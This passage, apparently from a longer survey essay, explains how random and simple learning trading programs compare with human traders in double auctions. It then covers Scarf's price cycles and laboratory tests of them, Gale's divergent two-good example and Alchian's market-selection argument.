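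### Price ceilings and chains of markets

If random traders reproduce an effect previously seen in human markets, the effect may not require any reasoning. Gode and Sunder's 2003 paper applies this idea to price ceilings above the equilibrium price. In laboratory experiments in the early 1980s, prices started out lower with such a ceiling than without one, and the difference disappeared as traders gained experience. In theory the ceiling should make no difference, since nobody needs to trade above it, and some economists had expected it to raise prices by giving sellers a number to coordinate on. The experimenters suggested that prices started lower because sellers lowered their opening asks and buyers responded with lower bids.

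Gode and Sunder took the values and costs from one of these experiments, with an equilibrium price of 46.5, and ran ZI-C traders through 100 trading periods. Without a price ceiling, the average price was 46.5. When the market rejected all bids and asks above 47, the average fell to 45.01, and prices fell most in the earliest trades of each period. The ceiling lowered the average by removing high offers and leaving low ones, although the programs did not respond to it.

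A ceiling's effect on efficiency is less clear. In the ten-person market, a ceiling of 6.50 would stop the buyers at 10 and 8 from making the high bids that most reliably beat the buyer at 4. It would also shut out the sellers at 7 and 9, who should not trade anyway. In the simulations with the experiment's values and costs, efficiency stayed high. Random traders could not reproduce the way human prices briefly overshot a ceiling after experimenters removed it, which Gode and Sunder attribute to people's memory of the ceiling. ZI-C traders also cannot learn to ignore a ceiling, as people did.

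Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder extended the experiment to chains of markets, which Duffy compares to supply chains. Producers sell in the market at one end, consumers buy in the market at the other, and middlemen trade in between. In the basic version, a middleman may buy a unit in one market only if he sells it in the next at the same moment, so every unit a producer sells reaches a consumer at once. With two, five or ten markets, prices and volumes quickly approached the equilibrium calculated from the producers' costs and the consumers' values, and efficiency was close to 100%.

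Efficiency fell when middlemen could hold stocks or sell units they did not yet have, especially in long chains. Prices stayed near equilibrium and so did not reveal the loss, but middlemen traded far more with each other than the theory predicts. According to Sunder, efficiency fell because inventories weaken market discipline. A middleman who has to resell immediately can buy only what someone further along the chain will pay for, whereas one who can hold stock may buy a unit that no consumer wants at that price.

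Random traders do worse still when sellers have to commit to a cost before they know what they will earn. Duffy describes an experiment by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox in which sellers paid a large fixed cost to enter the market and nothing per unit. A seller's average cost therefore depended on how many units they sold, which depended on how many other sellers entered. People were much less efficient in this market than in an ordinary double auction, and ZI traders were significantly less efficient than people. The no-loss constraint does little to help sellers who cannot tell in advance which trades will lose money.

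### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

Nobody assigns values and costs to the traders on a stock exchange, so an outsider cannot calculate its efficiency. *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2003) therefore tested whether random trading could predict the bid-ask spread (the gap between the lowest ask and the highest bid) and the price diffusion rate (how fast the variance of price changes grows with time).

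Their model has no values, costs or no-loss constraint. Impatient traders place market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Patient traders place limit orders, which name the worst price they will accept and wait in a queue. Both kinds of order arrive at random, and traders cancel waiting orders at random. The market's rules still restrict the prices of limit orders. A limit order to sell must be above the best bid and one to buy must be below the best ask, so each new order can change the prices allowed for the next limit order.

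The model predicts

average spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ), with f(x) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86x^(3/4),

where μ is the rate at which market orders arrive in shares, α is the rate of limit orders per unit of price, σ is the size of an order and δ is the rate of cancellation. Market orders use up the queue and widen the spread, while limit orders refill it. If limit orders arrive twice as fast and nothing else changes, the spread halves. The predicted diffusion rate is proportional to μ^(5/2)δ^(1/2)σ^(−1/2)α^(−2), so it would fall to a quarter.

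Farmer and colleagues derived both formulas before looking at the data. They then measured the order rates for eleven stocks on the London exchange's electronic order book between August 1998 and April 2000. The data included about six million orders and cancellations. The formulas accounted for 96% of the variation between stocks in the logarithm of the average spread, and 76% for the diffusion rate. A perfect model would give a slope of 1 when actual values are plotted against predicted ones on logarithmic scales. The estimated slopes were 0.99 ± 0.10 for the spread and 1.33 ± 0.25 for diffusion.

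Farmer and colleagues tested the model on only eleven stocks and had to make one rather arbitrary choice. Real traders concentrate their orders near the best prices, but the model spreads them evenly, so the researchers counted only the orders within a certain distance of the best prices. This choice mainly affects the overall level of the predictions, which is less informative than how well they track differences between stocks.

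The model was less successful with market impact, the amount by which an order of a given size moves the price. It correctly predicts that impact grows less than proportionally with order size. Rescaling the data by each stock's order rates, as the model suggests, also brought the eleven stocks close to a single curve. But the shape of the curve varied less between stocks than the model predicts.

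Farmer and colleagues also did not forecast how spreads would change from one day to the next. They compare their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature at a given moment but cannot be used alone to predict any of them. Calculating a stock's spread requires measuring its order rates over the same period, and those rates may well reflect traders' careful decisions about when to wait and when to cancel. The model also cannot be used to determine whether a share should trade at one pound or ten, and Farmer and colleagues accept that explaining price levels requires intelligent traders.

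## How much learning price convergence needs

Economists often cite Gode and Sunder's random (ZI-C) traders as evidence that a double auction extracts almost all the surplus and, separately, that its prices converge to equilibrium. Gjerstad and Dickhaut measured both in *Price Formation in Double Auctions* (1995). Their market had four buyers and four sellers with three units each, and an equilibrium price of $2.35. Over nine trading periods, they compared seven laboratory sessions with 100 simulations of ZI-C traders and 100 simulations of traders that learn from past offers.

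| Traders | Efficiency | Average distance from equilibrium price | Same, last two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZI-C | 96.8% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Learning programs | 98.8% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| People | 95.9% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Random traders were slightly more efficient than people, but their prices were almost five times as far from equilibrium.

Gode and Sunder reported convergence, but only within a single period. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers tend to trade first, which narrows the range of prices at which the rest can trade, so the last few trades take place near equilibrium. In the next period everyone has the same values and costs, and prices scatter again. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, doubt that anyone would call this pattern convergence. They imagine a grain exchange where the first contract of the day sells for 624 dollars, the next for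 371, the third for 736 and the last for 514, close to equilibrium, and much the same happens the day after.

The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for ZI-C traders, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for the learning programs. The human figure covers only periods 6 to 15, when people had already had some practice, but the programs' figure includes their first periods. A small standard deviation could also mean that prices settled at the wrong level, but the distances in the table show that they did not, at least in that market.

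### When the average price is wrong

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average of random traders' scattered prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the error follows from the probabilities of different bids and asks.

Suppose four buyers each value a unit at 150 and six sellers each have a cost of 50. At any price above 50, six sellers compete for at most four buyers, so the equilibrium price is 50. If the traders are ZI-C, then in each round a random buyer bids between 0 and 150 and a random seller asks between 50 and 200, in either order. If the bid reaches the ask, they trade at the price of the earlier offer. Otherwise both offers lapse.

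A trade requires an ask of at least 50 and a bid that is at least as high as the ask but no higher than 150. All such combinations are equally likely. On average, the ask is then a third of the way from 50 to 150, at 83.3, and the bid two thirds of the way, at 116.7. Each is equally likely to come first, so

average price = (83.3 + 116.7)/2 = 100,

which is twice the equilibrium price. Efficiency is still 100%, because all four buyers trade and each trade has a surplus of 100. But the sellers, who would earn nothing at the equilibrium price, get half the surplus.

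The average price among random traders does not depend on the numbers of buyers and sellers. With seven buyers and six sellers, the equilibrium price would be 150, but random traders would still average 100. Their average matches the equilibrium price when the ranges of bids and asks mirror each other around that price. In the ten-person market with values from 2 to 10 and costs from 1 to 9, the ranges are symmetric in this way if asks can go up to 11. Random prices there therefore average 5.50, the middle of the equilibrium band.

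Cliff and Bruten concluded that Gode and Sunder's price result was an artefact of their experimental design. People do better than Gode and Sunder's simulated traders when the supply curve is flat, meaning that all sellers have the same cost. Smith's test 4A used a flat supply curve, and prices reached equilibrium when he repeated it with real payments.

### Adjusting a profit margin

Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly less simple program, called zero-intelligence-plus (ZIP). A ZIP seller with cost c and profit margin m asks for c(1 + m), and a ZIP buyer with value v bids v(1 − m). Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, sets out the rules for changing the margin. After each offer in the market, a seller compares it with its own current price:

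1. If someone accepted an offer at or above its price, it raises its margin, because it could have charged more.
2. If another seller accepted a bid at or below its price, it lowers its margin.
3. If nobody accepted another seller's ask at or below its price, it also lowers its margin.

Sellers with nothing left to sell skip the last two rules. Buyers follow the same rules in reverse.

To decide how far to move, the program picks a target slightly beyond the offer it has just seen and covers a fraction β of the distance:

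new price = old price + β × (target − old price).

Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 is asking 100, and a rival's ask of 80 finds no buyer. With a target of 79 and β = 0.3, the seller cuts its price by 6.3 to 93.7, which reduces its margin from 100% to 87.4%. The full program also averages each step with earlier ones, so a single odd offer has less effect.

In the market with six sellers and four buyers, two sellers are always left over. They see asks fail and rivals sell for less, so they cut their margins, which pushes the price down toward 50. No ZIP trader estimates the equilibrium price or knows how many rivals it has. The same surplus of sellers had no effect on random traders' prices. Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP traders came significantly closer to the human data than ZI-C traders did. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), ZIP traders also behaved much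 like people in markets with flat supply or demand curves.

### Learning which offers succeed

Gjerstad and Dickhaut's programs use a little more information. A seller estimates the chance that a buyer will accept an ask of a as

A/(A + R),

where A is the number of recent offers that someone accepted at a price of a or higher, and R is the number of recent asks at a or lower that failed. It then looks for the ask with the highest expected profit.

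| Ask | Accepted at this price or higher | Failed at this price or lower | Estimated chance | Expected profit if cost is 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 2.40 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.125 |

With this record, the seller asks for about 2.40, varying the amount slightly to try new prices. It has no beliefs about anyone else's costs, values or strategy.

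In the simulations, the programs stored only the offers leading up to the last five trades, and memories of three to eight trades gave similar results. With no memory, the model reduces to ZI-C, so comparing the first two rows of the table at the start of this section shows fairly directly what a short memory contributes. It adds about two points of efficiency and reduces the distance from equilibrium by 80%.

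### Who imposes the no-loss constraint?

Gode and Sunder attributed the efficiency of their markets to market discipline, which they took to include the no-loss constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no real market could impose that constraint. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But a buyer with 200 dollars who values a unit at 50 can afford to pay 150 for it, and only her own judgment stops her. To enforce the constraint, the exchange would have to find out that she values the unit at 50 and take away her other 150 dollars.

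Gjerstad and Shachat therefore classify the constraint as individual rationality, meaning that a trader attempts only trades that do not leave her worse off. On this reading, the 20-point difference in efficiency between ZI-C and ZI-U traders shows that behavior matters. They add that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved a more general result in 1975. In a simple trading process, random proposals eventually lead to an efficient allocation as long as no trader proposes a trade that would leave her worse off.

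Sunder accepts that the no-loss constraint is a form of individual rationality, but considers it so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a market's requirement that traders settle their debts. The two can coincide in the laboratory, where an experimenter who assigned the values can reject a losing bid. *Institution vs. Behavior* (2023) notes that Smith's 1982 list of conditions for a working experimental market included a no-loss rule on bids and asks. The two requirements are also nearly the same for a dealer with no capital, who has to pay for each unit with the money from reselling it. But they differ for a shopper with savings, who can make many bad purchases before she runs out of money.

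Gjerstad and Shachat seem right that the constraint against trading at a loss usually comes from traders' behavior rather than the market's rules, and Sunder seems right that it requires little of them. The source matters because if the constraint comes from behavior, a forecast of efficiency can't rest on the market's rules alone. It must also assume that traders recognize a losing trade. That is easy when an experimenter has written the value on a card. A company bidding for an oil field may not know what the field is worth, so it can intend never to make a loss and still bid too much.

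### Second chances

Gode and Sunder's experiment also assumes a market rule that each trade cancels all remaining offers, so traders with unaccepted offers get to draw new ones. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) tested how much this rule matters by simulating markets of 200 ZI-C traders. Each trader wanted to buy or sell one unit, with values and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1.

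Efficiency averaged 91.0% when each trade cleared the old offers, but 49.7% when offers stayed in place until someone accepted them. The best of 500 markets without clearing (68.4%) was less efficient than the worst of 500 with it (75.9%). Almost all the loss without clearing came from profitable trades that nobody made. A buyer with a value of 0.9 who happened to bid 0.1 could not change that bid, because the session ended once everyone had made an offer.

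Random traders therefore need another chance to trade when an offer fails, and clearing old offers is one way to give them that chance. Clearing after only 70% of trades worked about as well as clearing after every trade. People can create the chance themselves by raising a bid that fails. This fits the finding in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* that learning greatly increases efficiency when old offers stay in place but slightly reduces it when they are cleared after trades.

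But clearing also widens the average gap between the best bid and the best ask from 0.15 to 0.33, which gives extra-marginal traders more room to trade. Even at 91% efficiency, the traders who should trade received only about 71% of the profits they would have made at the equilibrium price.

Which market rules work better can depend on how the traders behave. Cliff (2006), in *ZIP60*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best solutions so far, to choose both the settings of ZIP traders and the share of offers that came from sellers. Earlier searches with the original eight-parameter ZIP had often found lopsided auctions that seemed to work better than the ordinary double auction, but searches with a 60-parameter version found them much less often. Cliff concluded that the earlier improvements probably resulted from the traders' simplicity.

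### Contests between trading programs

Contests between trading programs give little evidence that more learning increases profits. In a Santa Fe Institute tournament, with results published in 1993, more than 30 programs competed for $10,000 in prizes. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, made no offers for most of the period. It waited until the best bid and ask were close together, someone asked less than the lowest price of the previous period, or time was running out, and then took the deal if it was profitable enough. It beat programs that forecast prices statistically, optimized explicitly or used learning algorithms. But it depends on other traders to make offers, and Cliff notes that it does badly against copies of itself.

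Later studies found that even simpler programs can succeed. *Methods Matter* (2020) reports that a program with no intelligence routinely outperforms ones based on AI. Cliff (2021) finds that two strategies that never learn can, in some circumstances, beat many that do. One of them, Giveaway, always bids its full value when buying and asks its cost when selling. It can still profit because the earlier offer sets the price, so a Giveaway buyer with a value of 150 who meets an ask of 70 pays 70.

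Programs have also earned more than people. In six experiments at IBM in 2001, ZIP traders earned on average 103% of what they would have earned at the equilibrium price, a modified version of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's program earned 102%, and people earned 88%. The difference between the two programs is too small to be very informative, especially since ZIP was in only two of the experiments. The modified Gjerstad–Dickhaut program had beaten ZIP in markets without people, so the ranking depended on who else was trading.

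These contests are weak evidence about price convergence because they reward traders for capturing profit from each other. Kaplan's program would accept a profitable deal however far the price was from equilibrium, so its success does not show that prices can reach equilibrium without any trader learning.

### Forecasts that need a model of the trader

Forecasting that a double auction for a single good will realize most of its surplus often requires assuming only that traders avoid losses and can try again when an offer fails. Forecasting the price usually requires assuming that they also respond to the offers they see.

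Without this assumption, even the predicted direction of a price change can be wrong. In the market with six sellers and four buyers, if the buyers' value for a unit rises from 150 to 170, the equilibrium price stays at 50 because sellers still outnumber buyers, but random traders' average price rises from 100 to 110. If instead three more buyers arrive and all seven value a unit at 150, the equilibrium price jumps from 50 to 150, but random traders' average price stays at 100. Random traders' prices depend on the values and costs of those who trade, but not on whether anyone is left without a partner.

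Predicting that prices will approach equilibrium does not require knowing exactly how traders learn. ZIP traders adjust a margin and Gjerstad and Dickhaut's programs estimate probabilities, yet both bring prices close to equilibrium. The details matter more for predicting how quickly prices adjust. When Gjerstad and Dickhaut raised all values and costs by 50 cents after five periods, their programs took about two periods to settle near the new equilibrium, and a longer memory could slow them. Forecasting individual profits requires the most detail, because a strategy that wins against one set of rivals can lose against another.

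## Price adjustment with several goods

The price of a single good moves toward equilibrium if it rises when buyers want more than sellers offer and falls when they want less. With several goods, each price also affects demand for the others. For example, a higher price of coffee makes coffee growers richer, so they may buy more bread or keep more of their own coffee.

Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century French economist, imagined how the prices of all goods might settle together. Plott (2001), in *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets*, describes the usual version. An auctioneer announces a price for every good, and people report how much they would buy or sell. He raises the price of each good in excess demand, lowers the others and asks again. Nobody trades until every market clears. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for groping.

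In the 1950s, Arrow and Debreu proved under very general conditions that prices exist at which all markets clear, but their proof does not show that the auctioneer will find them. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave the first examples of economies in which the auctioneer never finds these prices, even though every consumer chooses consistently.

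### Apples, bananas and coconuts

Scarf's simplest economy has three goods, here apples, bananas and coconuts, and three consumers who each own one unit of a different good. The apple owner wants apples and bananas in equal amounts, so an extra apple is worth nothing to her without an extra banana. The banana owner wants bananas and coconuts in the same way, and the coconut owner wants coconuts and apples.

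Let the prices be p₁ for apples, p₂ for bananas and p₃ for coconuts. The apple owner's income is p₁, the value of her apple, which pays for p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units each of apples and bananas. She therefore sells the remaining p₂/(p₁ + p₂) of her apple. The coconut owner wants to buy p₃/(p₁ + p₃) of an apple. Excess demand for apples is the difference, and the other two follow the same pattern:

z₁ = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

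z₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − p₃/(p₂ + p₃)

z₃ = p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − p₁/(p₁ + p₃)

All three excess demands are zero only when the prices are equal. Suppose apples cost 2 and the other goods cost 1. The coconut owner buys a third of an apple instead of a half. But the apple owner, now richer, keeps more of her apple and sells only a third of it. Excess demand for apples is therefore zero, so their price doesn't fall, even though it is twice that of the other goods. The apple owner spends part of her extra income on bananas, so their price starts to rise.

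The table follows prices from there when each one changes at a rate equal to its excess demand.

| Apples | Bananas | Coconuts | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.73 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.73 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1.65 | 0.73 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |

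After the last row, prices return to the first and the cycle starts again.

Scarf proved that this goes on forever by finding two quantities that never change. One is the sum of the squared prices, which changes at the rate

2(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃).

The expression in brackets is the value of everything people want to buy minus the value of everything they want to sell. Each consumer spends exactly what she earns, so this difference is zero.

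The other is the product of the three prices, which changes at the rate z₁p₂p₃ + z₂p₁p₃ + z₃p₁p₂. The two terms with the denominator p₁ + p₂ combine to p₃(p₁² − p₂²)/(p₁ + p₂), which simplifies to p₃(p₁ − p₂). The other terms combine in the same way, so the rate is

p₃(p₁ − p₂) + p₁(p₂ − p₃) + p₂(p₃ − p₁) = 0.

In the table, the squares of the prices always add up to 6 and the product of the prices is always 2. If the prices were equal and their squares added up to 6, each would be about 1.41 and their product would be 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, the prices can never become equal. The same is true of any other unequal starting prices, because for a given sum of squares the product is largest when the prices are equal.

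This example is extreme because nobody in it will accept more of one good in place of another, so Scarf built more examples with smoother preferences and less lopsided holdings. Prices still failed to settle. He considered instability "a relatively common phenomenon", though he could not say exactly which economies have it.

He also listed the cases that economists knew to be stable. The most important is an economy in which all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good raises excess demand for every other. His own economy violates this condition because when bananas become more expensive, the apple owner has to sell more of her apple to pay for them, so excess demand for apples falls.

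### How little rationality rules out

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that Scarf's cycle is one of a vast range of possibilities. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem applies to any continuous formula that gives an excess demand for each good at each set of prices, provided that multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing and the total value of the excess demands is zero. It states that, as long as no price is too close to zero, some group of consumers with consistent preferences has exactly this excess demand. The group needs no more members than there are goods.

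Knowing only that consumers are rational therefore tells an economist almost nothing about how prices will move. There may be many equilibria, and tâtonnement may converge, cycle or move without settling into any pattern. The theorem does not show that such behavior is likely, because its proof can use whatever consumers the formula requires. But a forecaster who expects prices to settle has to assume more about consumers than that they are rational.

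Random choice can impose more order than rationality does. Suppose a large number of Becker's impulsive households replace each of Scarf's consumers. They own the same goods but choose at random, so they spend on average a third of their income on each good. For every three households, one of each kind, total income is p₁ + p₂ + p₃, and average excess demand for apples is

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/(3p₁) − 1.

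With apples at 2 and the other goods at 1, excess demand is −1/3 for apples and +1/3 for bananas and coconuts, so the price of apples falls and the others rise. All goods are gross substitutes in this economy, so tâtonnement brings the prices together. Consistent consumers who always spent a third of their income on each good would have the same effect. The result depends on average spending shares staying the same when prices change, which is one of the conditions for orderly demand that Becker's argument required.

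### Cycles in laboratory markets

Real markets have no auctioneer, and people trade before prices have settled, so the cycle might not occur in them. Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, tested this with people trading in double auctions. The average price in each period followed the path that the tâtonnement model predicted. Prices converged when the traders had holdings for which the model predicted convergence, and circled in the predicted direction when they had holdings for which it predicted cycles. Within a period, prices tended only weakly to follow the path.

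In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay repeated the experiment in six sessions of 15 people, with cash in place of coconuts. Each person started every period with 10 apples, 20 bananas or 400 units of cash, and the equilibrium prices were 40 for apples and 20 for bananas. Over 15 four-minute periods, prices in all six sessions moved counterclockwise around the equilibrium, as predicted, without obviously getting closer to it. A statistical test found no significant trend toward or away from equilibrium, although the estimated trend was away from it.

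A harder test is for the model to predict different movements around the same equilibrium. Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018), in *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, ran two versions of the economy at Caltech, both with equilibrium prices of 40 and 20. Traders' tastes and holdings differed between versions, so the model predicted that prices would spiral outward clockwise in one and counterclockwise in the other. In six sessions with 9 to 18 people each, prices generally turned in the predicted direction. Their average distance from equilibrium roughly doubled between the first trades and the last, from 18 to 37. The distance increased in every session, but the trend was statistically significant in only two, so the evidence for outward spirals comes mainly from the pooled data.

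Because of the instability, traders earned about 75% of what they would have earned in equilibrium, and about a quarter of each good ended up with people who had no use for it. In most periods nobody traded in the last minute, so traders had not run out of time. Efficiency also tended to fall in later periods as prices moved away from equilibrium, whereas experience usually raises it.

Equilibrium predicted prices poorly in these markets, but excess demand predicted well whether prices would rise or fall. Gillen and colleagues found that a good's price responded mainly to its own excess demand and less to excess demand for the other good. Making these predictions required knowing what each kind of trader wanted and owned, which experimenters know because they assign it, but did not require a model of how anyone bids or learns. The experimenters chose economies for their instability, so the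 sessions cannot show how often real economies cycle.

Tâtonnement works better for predicting double auctions than for running a market. Plott reports that experimenters have tried it with several goods and real people, and in many of these experiments nobody completed a trade. People are not committed to the quantities they report, so they report quantities they would not accept, or try to manipulate the price.

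A different trading rule can stop the cycles. In six further sessions, Goeree and Lindsay had each trader submit a schedule of how much she would buy at each of a range of prices. A computer added up the schedules and found the prices at which all markets cleared. Average prices were 40.6 and 22.2, close to the equilibrium of 40 and 20. Walras's auctioneer learns only the excess demand at the prices he has just announced, but the computer could use the complete schedules to calculate how excess demand would change at other prices.

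Public prices may contribute to the instability. Gillen and colleagues cite simulations by Herbert Gintis in which an economy like Scarf's did reach equilibrium when traders knew only their private prices. Gintis conjectured that a public price coordinates traders' responses and so creates the cycle.

### When a higher price increases the shortage

With only two goods, prices cannot cycle around an equilibrium, because only one relative price can change. That price can still move away from equilibrium, as David Gale showed with an example in 1963. In a small version of his example, a farmer has 60 kilos of coffee and a baker has 60 loaves of bread. The farmer wants half a loaf for every kilo of coffee she keeps, and the baker wants two loaves for every kilo he buys. If coffee costs p loaves a kilo, the farmer wants to sell 30/(p + 0.5) kilos and the baker wants to buy 60/(p + 2).

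| Price of coffee in loaves | Kilos the baker wants | Kilos the farmer offers | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The baker's demand for coffee slopes downward, as Becker would expect. But a higher coffee price also makes the farmer richer, so she keeps more coffee, and her sales fall faster than the baker's purchases. Above a price of 1, this creates a coffee shortage, which pushes the price up further. In the limit, the farmer gets 30 loaves for almost no coffee. Below a price of 1, there is a surplus of coffee, and the price keeps falling in the baker's favor.

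In *Extreme Walrasian Dynamics*, Crockett, Oprea and Plott (2011) ran an economy of this kind as a double auction. Prices diverged as the model predicted, and in most sessions one side eventually gained more than 20 times as much as the other. The disadvantaged traders kept trading for pennies, unlike Smith's sellers, who held out when the equilibrium price left them with nothing.

Fukuda, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *Walrasian Dynamics with Endowment Changes*, ran four sessions of 20 students each, with an equilibrium price between about 160 and 185. Halfway through each session, without warning, they changed how much of each good the students started with. This hardly changed the equilibrium, but it reversed the prediction of whether prices would move toward it or away from it. In two sessions, prices that had drifted away came back to the equilibrium range after the change. In the other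 two, prices that had been close to the range rose away from it.

The predictions worked better for divergence than for convergence. Efficiency was higher when the equilibrium was unstable, so a market can evidently be efficient even when prices are not close to the competitive price.

### Efficient trades at other prices

In markets for a single good, a trade's price only determines how the buyer and seller split the surplus. With several goods, the price also changes what both of them can afford and want to trade next. There may also be no surplus in money to add up to measure efficiency, so economists instead call an allocation efficient if no further exchange could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

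Suppose one trader has 80 apples and 20 bananas, another has 20 apples and 80 bananas, and each wants to maximize the product of her two holdings. At the competitive price of one banana per apple, they swap 30 for 30 and each ends up with 50 of both. If the first trader instead gives 35 apples for 25 bananas, she ends up with 45 of each and the other with 55 of each. Both are better off than at the start, and no further exchange can benefit both, so this allocation is efficient too, even though the apples sold for only 0.71 bananas each. Many other splits would also be efficient.

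Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, simulated random traders in four economies with two goods. For small exchanges of a fixed size, each trader drew its bids and asks at random from those that would make it better off. When the highest bid exceeded the lowest ask, the two traders exchanged at the midpoint. Trade continued until no mutually beneficial exchange of that size was left, so all four economies reached an efficient allocation, to within the size of one trade.

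In repeated simulations, however, the final holdings clustered around a point some way from the competitive allocation. The price of a random trade tends to fall in the middle of the range that both sides would accept, and this middle shifts as their holdings change. In a competitive equilibrium, every trade happens at the same price. The prices of late trades came close to the competitive price, but earlier trades had already moved wealth from one side to the other.

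People in a single session had a similar problem. Gode and colleagues had 28 participants walk around a room and swap red and green chips. They got close to an efficient allocation, but the average price was 0.64 green chips per red chip, while the competitive price was 0.49. The group that started with most of the red chips did about 10% better than in equilibrium, and the other group did about 7% worse. The comparison with the simulations is loose, because people haggled in pairs and had no chance to learn over several periods. *Price Dynamics in an Exchange Economy* reports an experiment in which six buyers and six sellers came very close to the competitive price and allocation. Learning can close the gap for programs as well. Mapping Ignorance's *Experimenting with markets* describes a simple learning rule, published by Sean Crockett, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder in 2008, that reaches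 competitive equilibrium.

Random traders who accept only exchanges that make them better off could not make a first trade in Scarf's economy. The apple owner wants bananas, but the banana owner has no use for apples, and every other pair has the same problem. Someone must first accept a good she does not want in order to exchange it later, as the students in the laboratory did with cash. This takes a little more foresight than avoiding losses.

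### Computing an equilibrium

If price adjustment fails, an economist can still try to compute the equilibrium directly. *Scarf Instability and Production* (Fukiharu and Imamura, 2009) traces this approach to Scarf's instability result, after which Scarf developed an algorithm for finding equilibrium prices. Economists now evaluate policies with large numerical models that grew out of this work.

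When all goods are gross substitutes, fast methods can approximate an equilibrium as closely as desired. But when people want goods in fixed proportions, computer scientists have shown that finding an equilibrium is, in general, at least as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If no such method exists, markets cannot always reach equilibrium quickly either, whatever their trading rules and however clever their traders.

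These results concern the hardest cases, and real economies may be easier. Computational difficulty also doesn't explain Scarf's cycles. The equilibrium of his three-person economy is easy to find, because the prices must be equal, but the auctioneer's rule keeps prices cycling around it forever.

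## Survival of profitable firms

In an industry, firms that keep losing money eventually close, while profitable ones can use their earnings to expand. Economists call this process market selection. It is absent from the markets described so far, where traders stay until the end however badly they do. A forecaster who understands market selection may be able to predict how an industry will change without knowing how any manager makes decisions. Economists disagree about how much can be predicted this way, especially about whether the surviving firms will behave as if they were maximizing profit.

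### Do managers calculate marginal costs?

In the textbook theory, a firm increases its output until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals the revenue from selling it. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. Richard Lester attacked the theory again in 1946, mainly over how firms decide how many workers to employ, and Fritz Machlup defended it. Critics thought they could refute the theory by showing that managers could not do the calculations. They also cited findings that wages had almost no effect on how many workers firms wanted.

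Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, returned to an analogy he had used in the dispute. A theoretical driver who wants to overtake a truck estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, and works out how fast she can accelerate, while a real driver just sizes up the situation and goes. The theory can still predict that fog will slow the traffic. It cannot predict the speed of the traffic or of a particular driver, and any prediction of how fog will affect that driver is only a guess. The prediction about traffic also requires many cars, because a few confident drivers might not slow down at all.

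Machlup argued that economists should use the theory of the firm to predict how a wage rise will affect the price of cotton textiles, not what any particular company will charge. If many firms compete, managers' aims other than profit matter little for this purpose. Suppose a higher tariff shuts out foreign competitors and domestic managers spend some of the extra profit on golf and longer coffee breaks. Output will then rise a little less than it otherwise would, but Machlup thought it very unlikely to fall.

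Machlup's defense does not fully explain why firms that never do the calculation should respond in the direction it implies. In 1950 Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California at Los Angeles, offered an explanation that did not depend on what managers were thinking. He later called both Lester's and Machlup's positions irrelevant.

### Alchian's argument

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* starts from the premise that nobody can follow an instruction to maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Suppose one project will earn either 40 or 60, and another will either lose 50 or earn 170, with even odds in both cases. The second has the higher average, 60 against 50, but the first does better half the time, so a manager who wants the largest profit cannot know which to choose. She could pick the higher average, but Alchian objected that this rule leaves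 out the risk, which is what makes the choice difficult.

Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces this premise to Alchian's work at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. Alchian had studied the production of 22 types of wartime aircraft. The usual formulas for predicting the labor needed to build 1,000 planes were off by 25% on average, so planners could not rely on them to choose between programs with similar costs.

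The second premise is that survival depends on realized profits, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. A firm has to cover its costs, which only requires doing better than its actual rivals. Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

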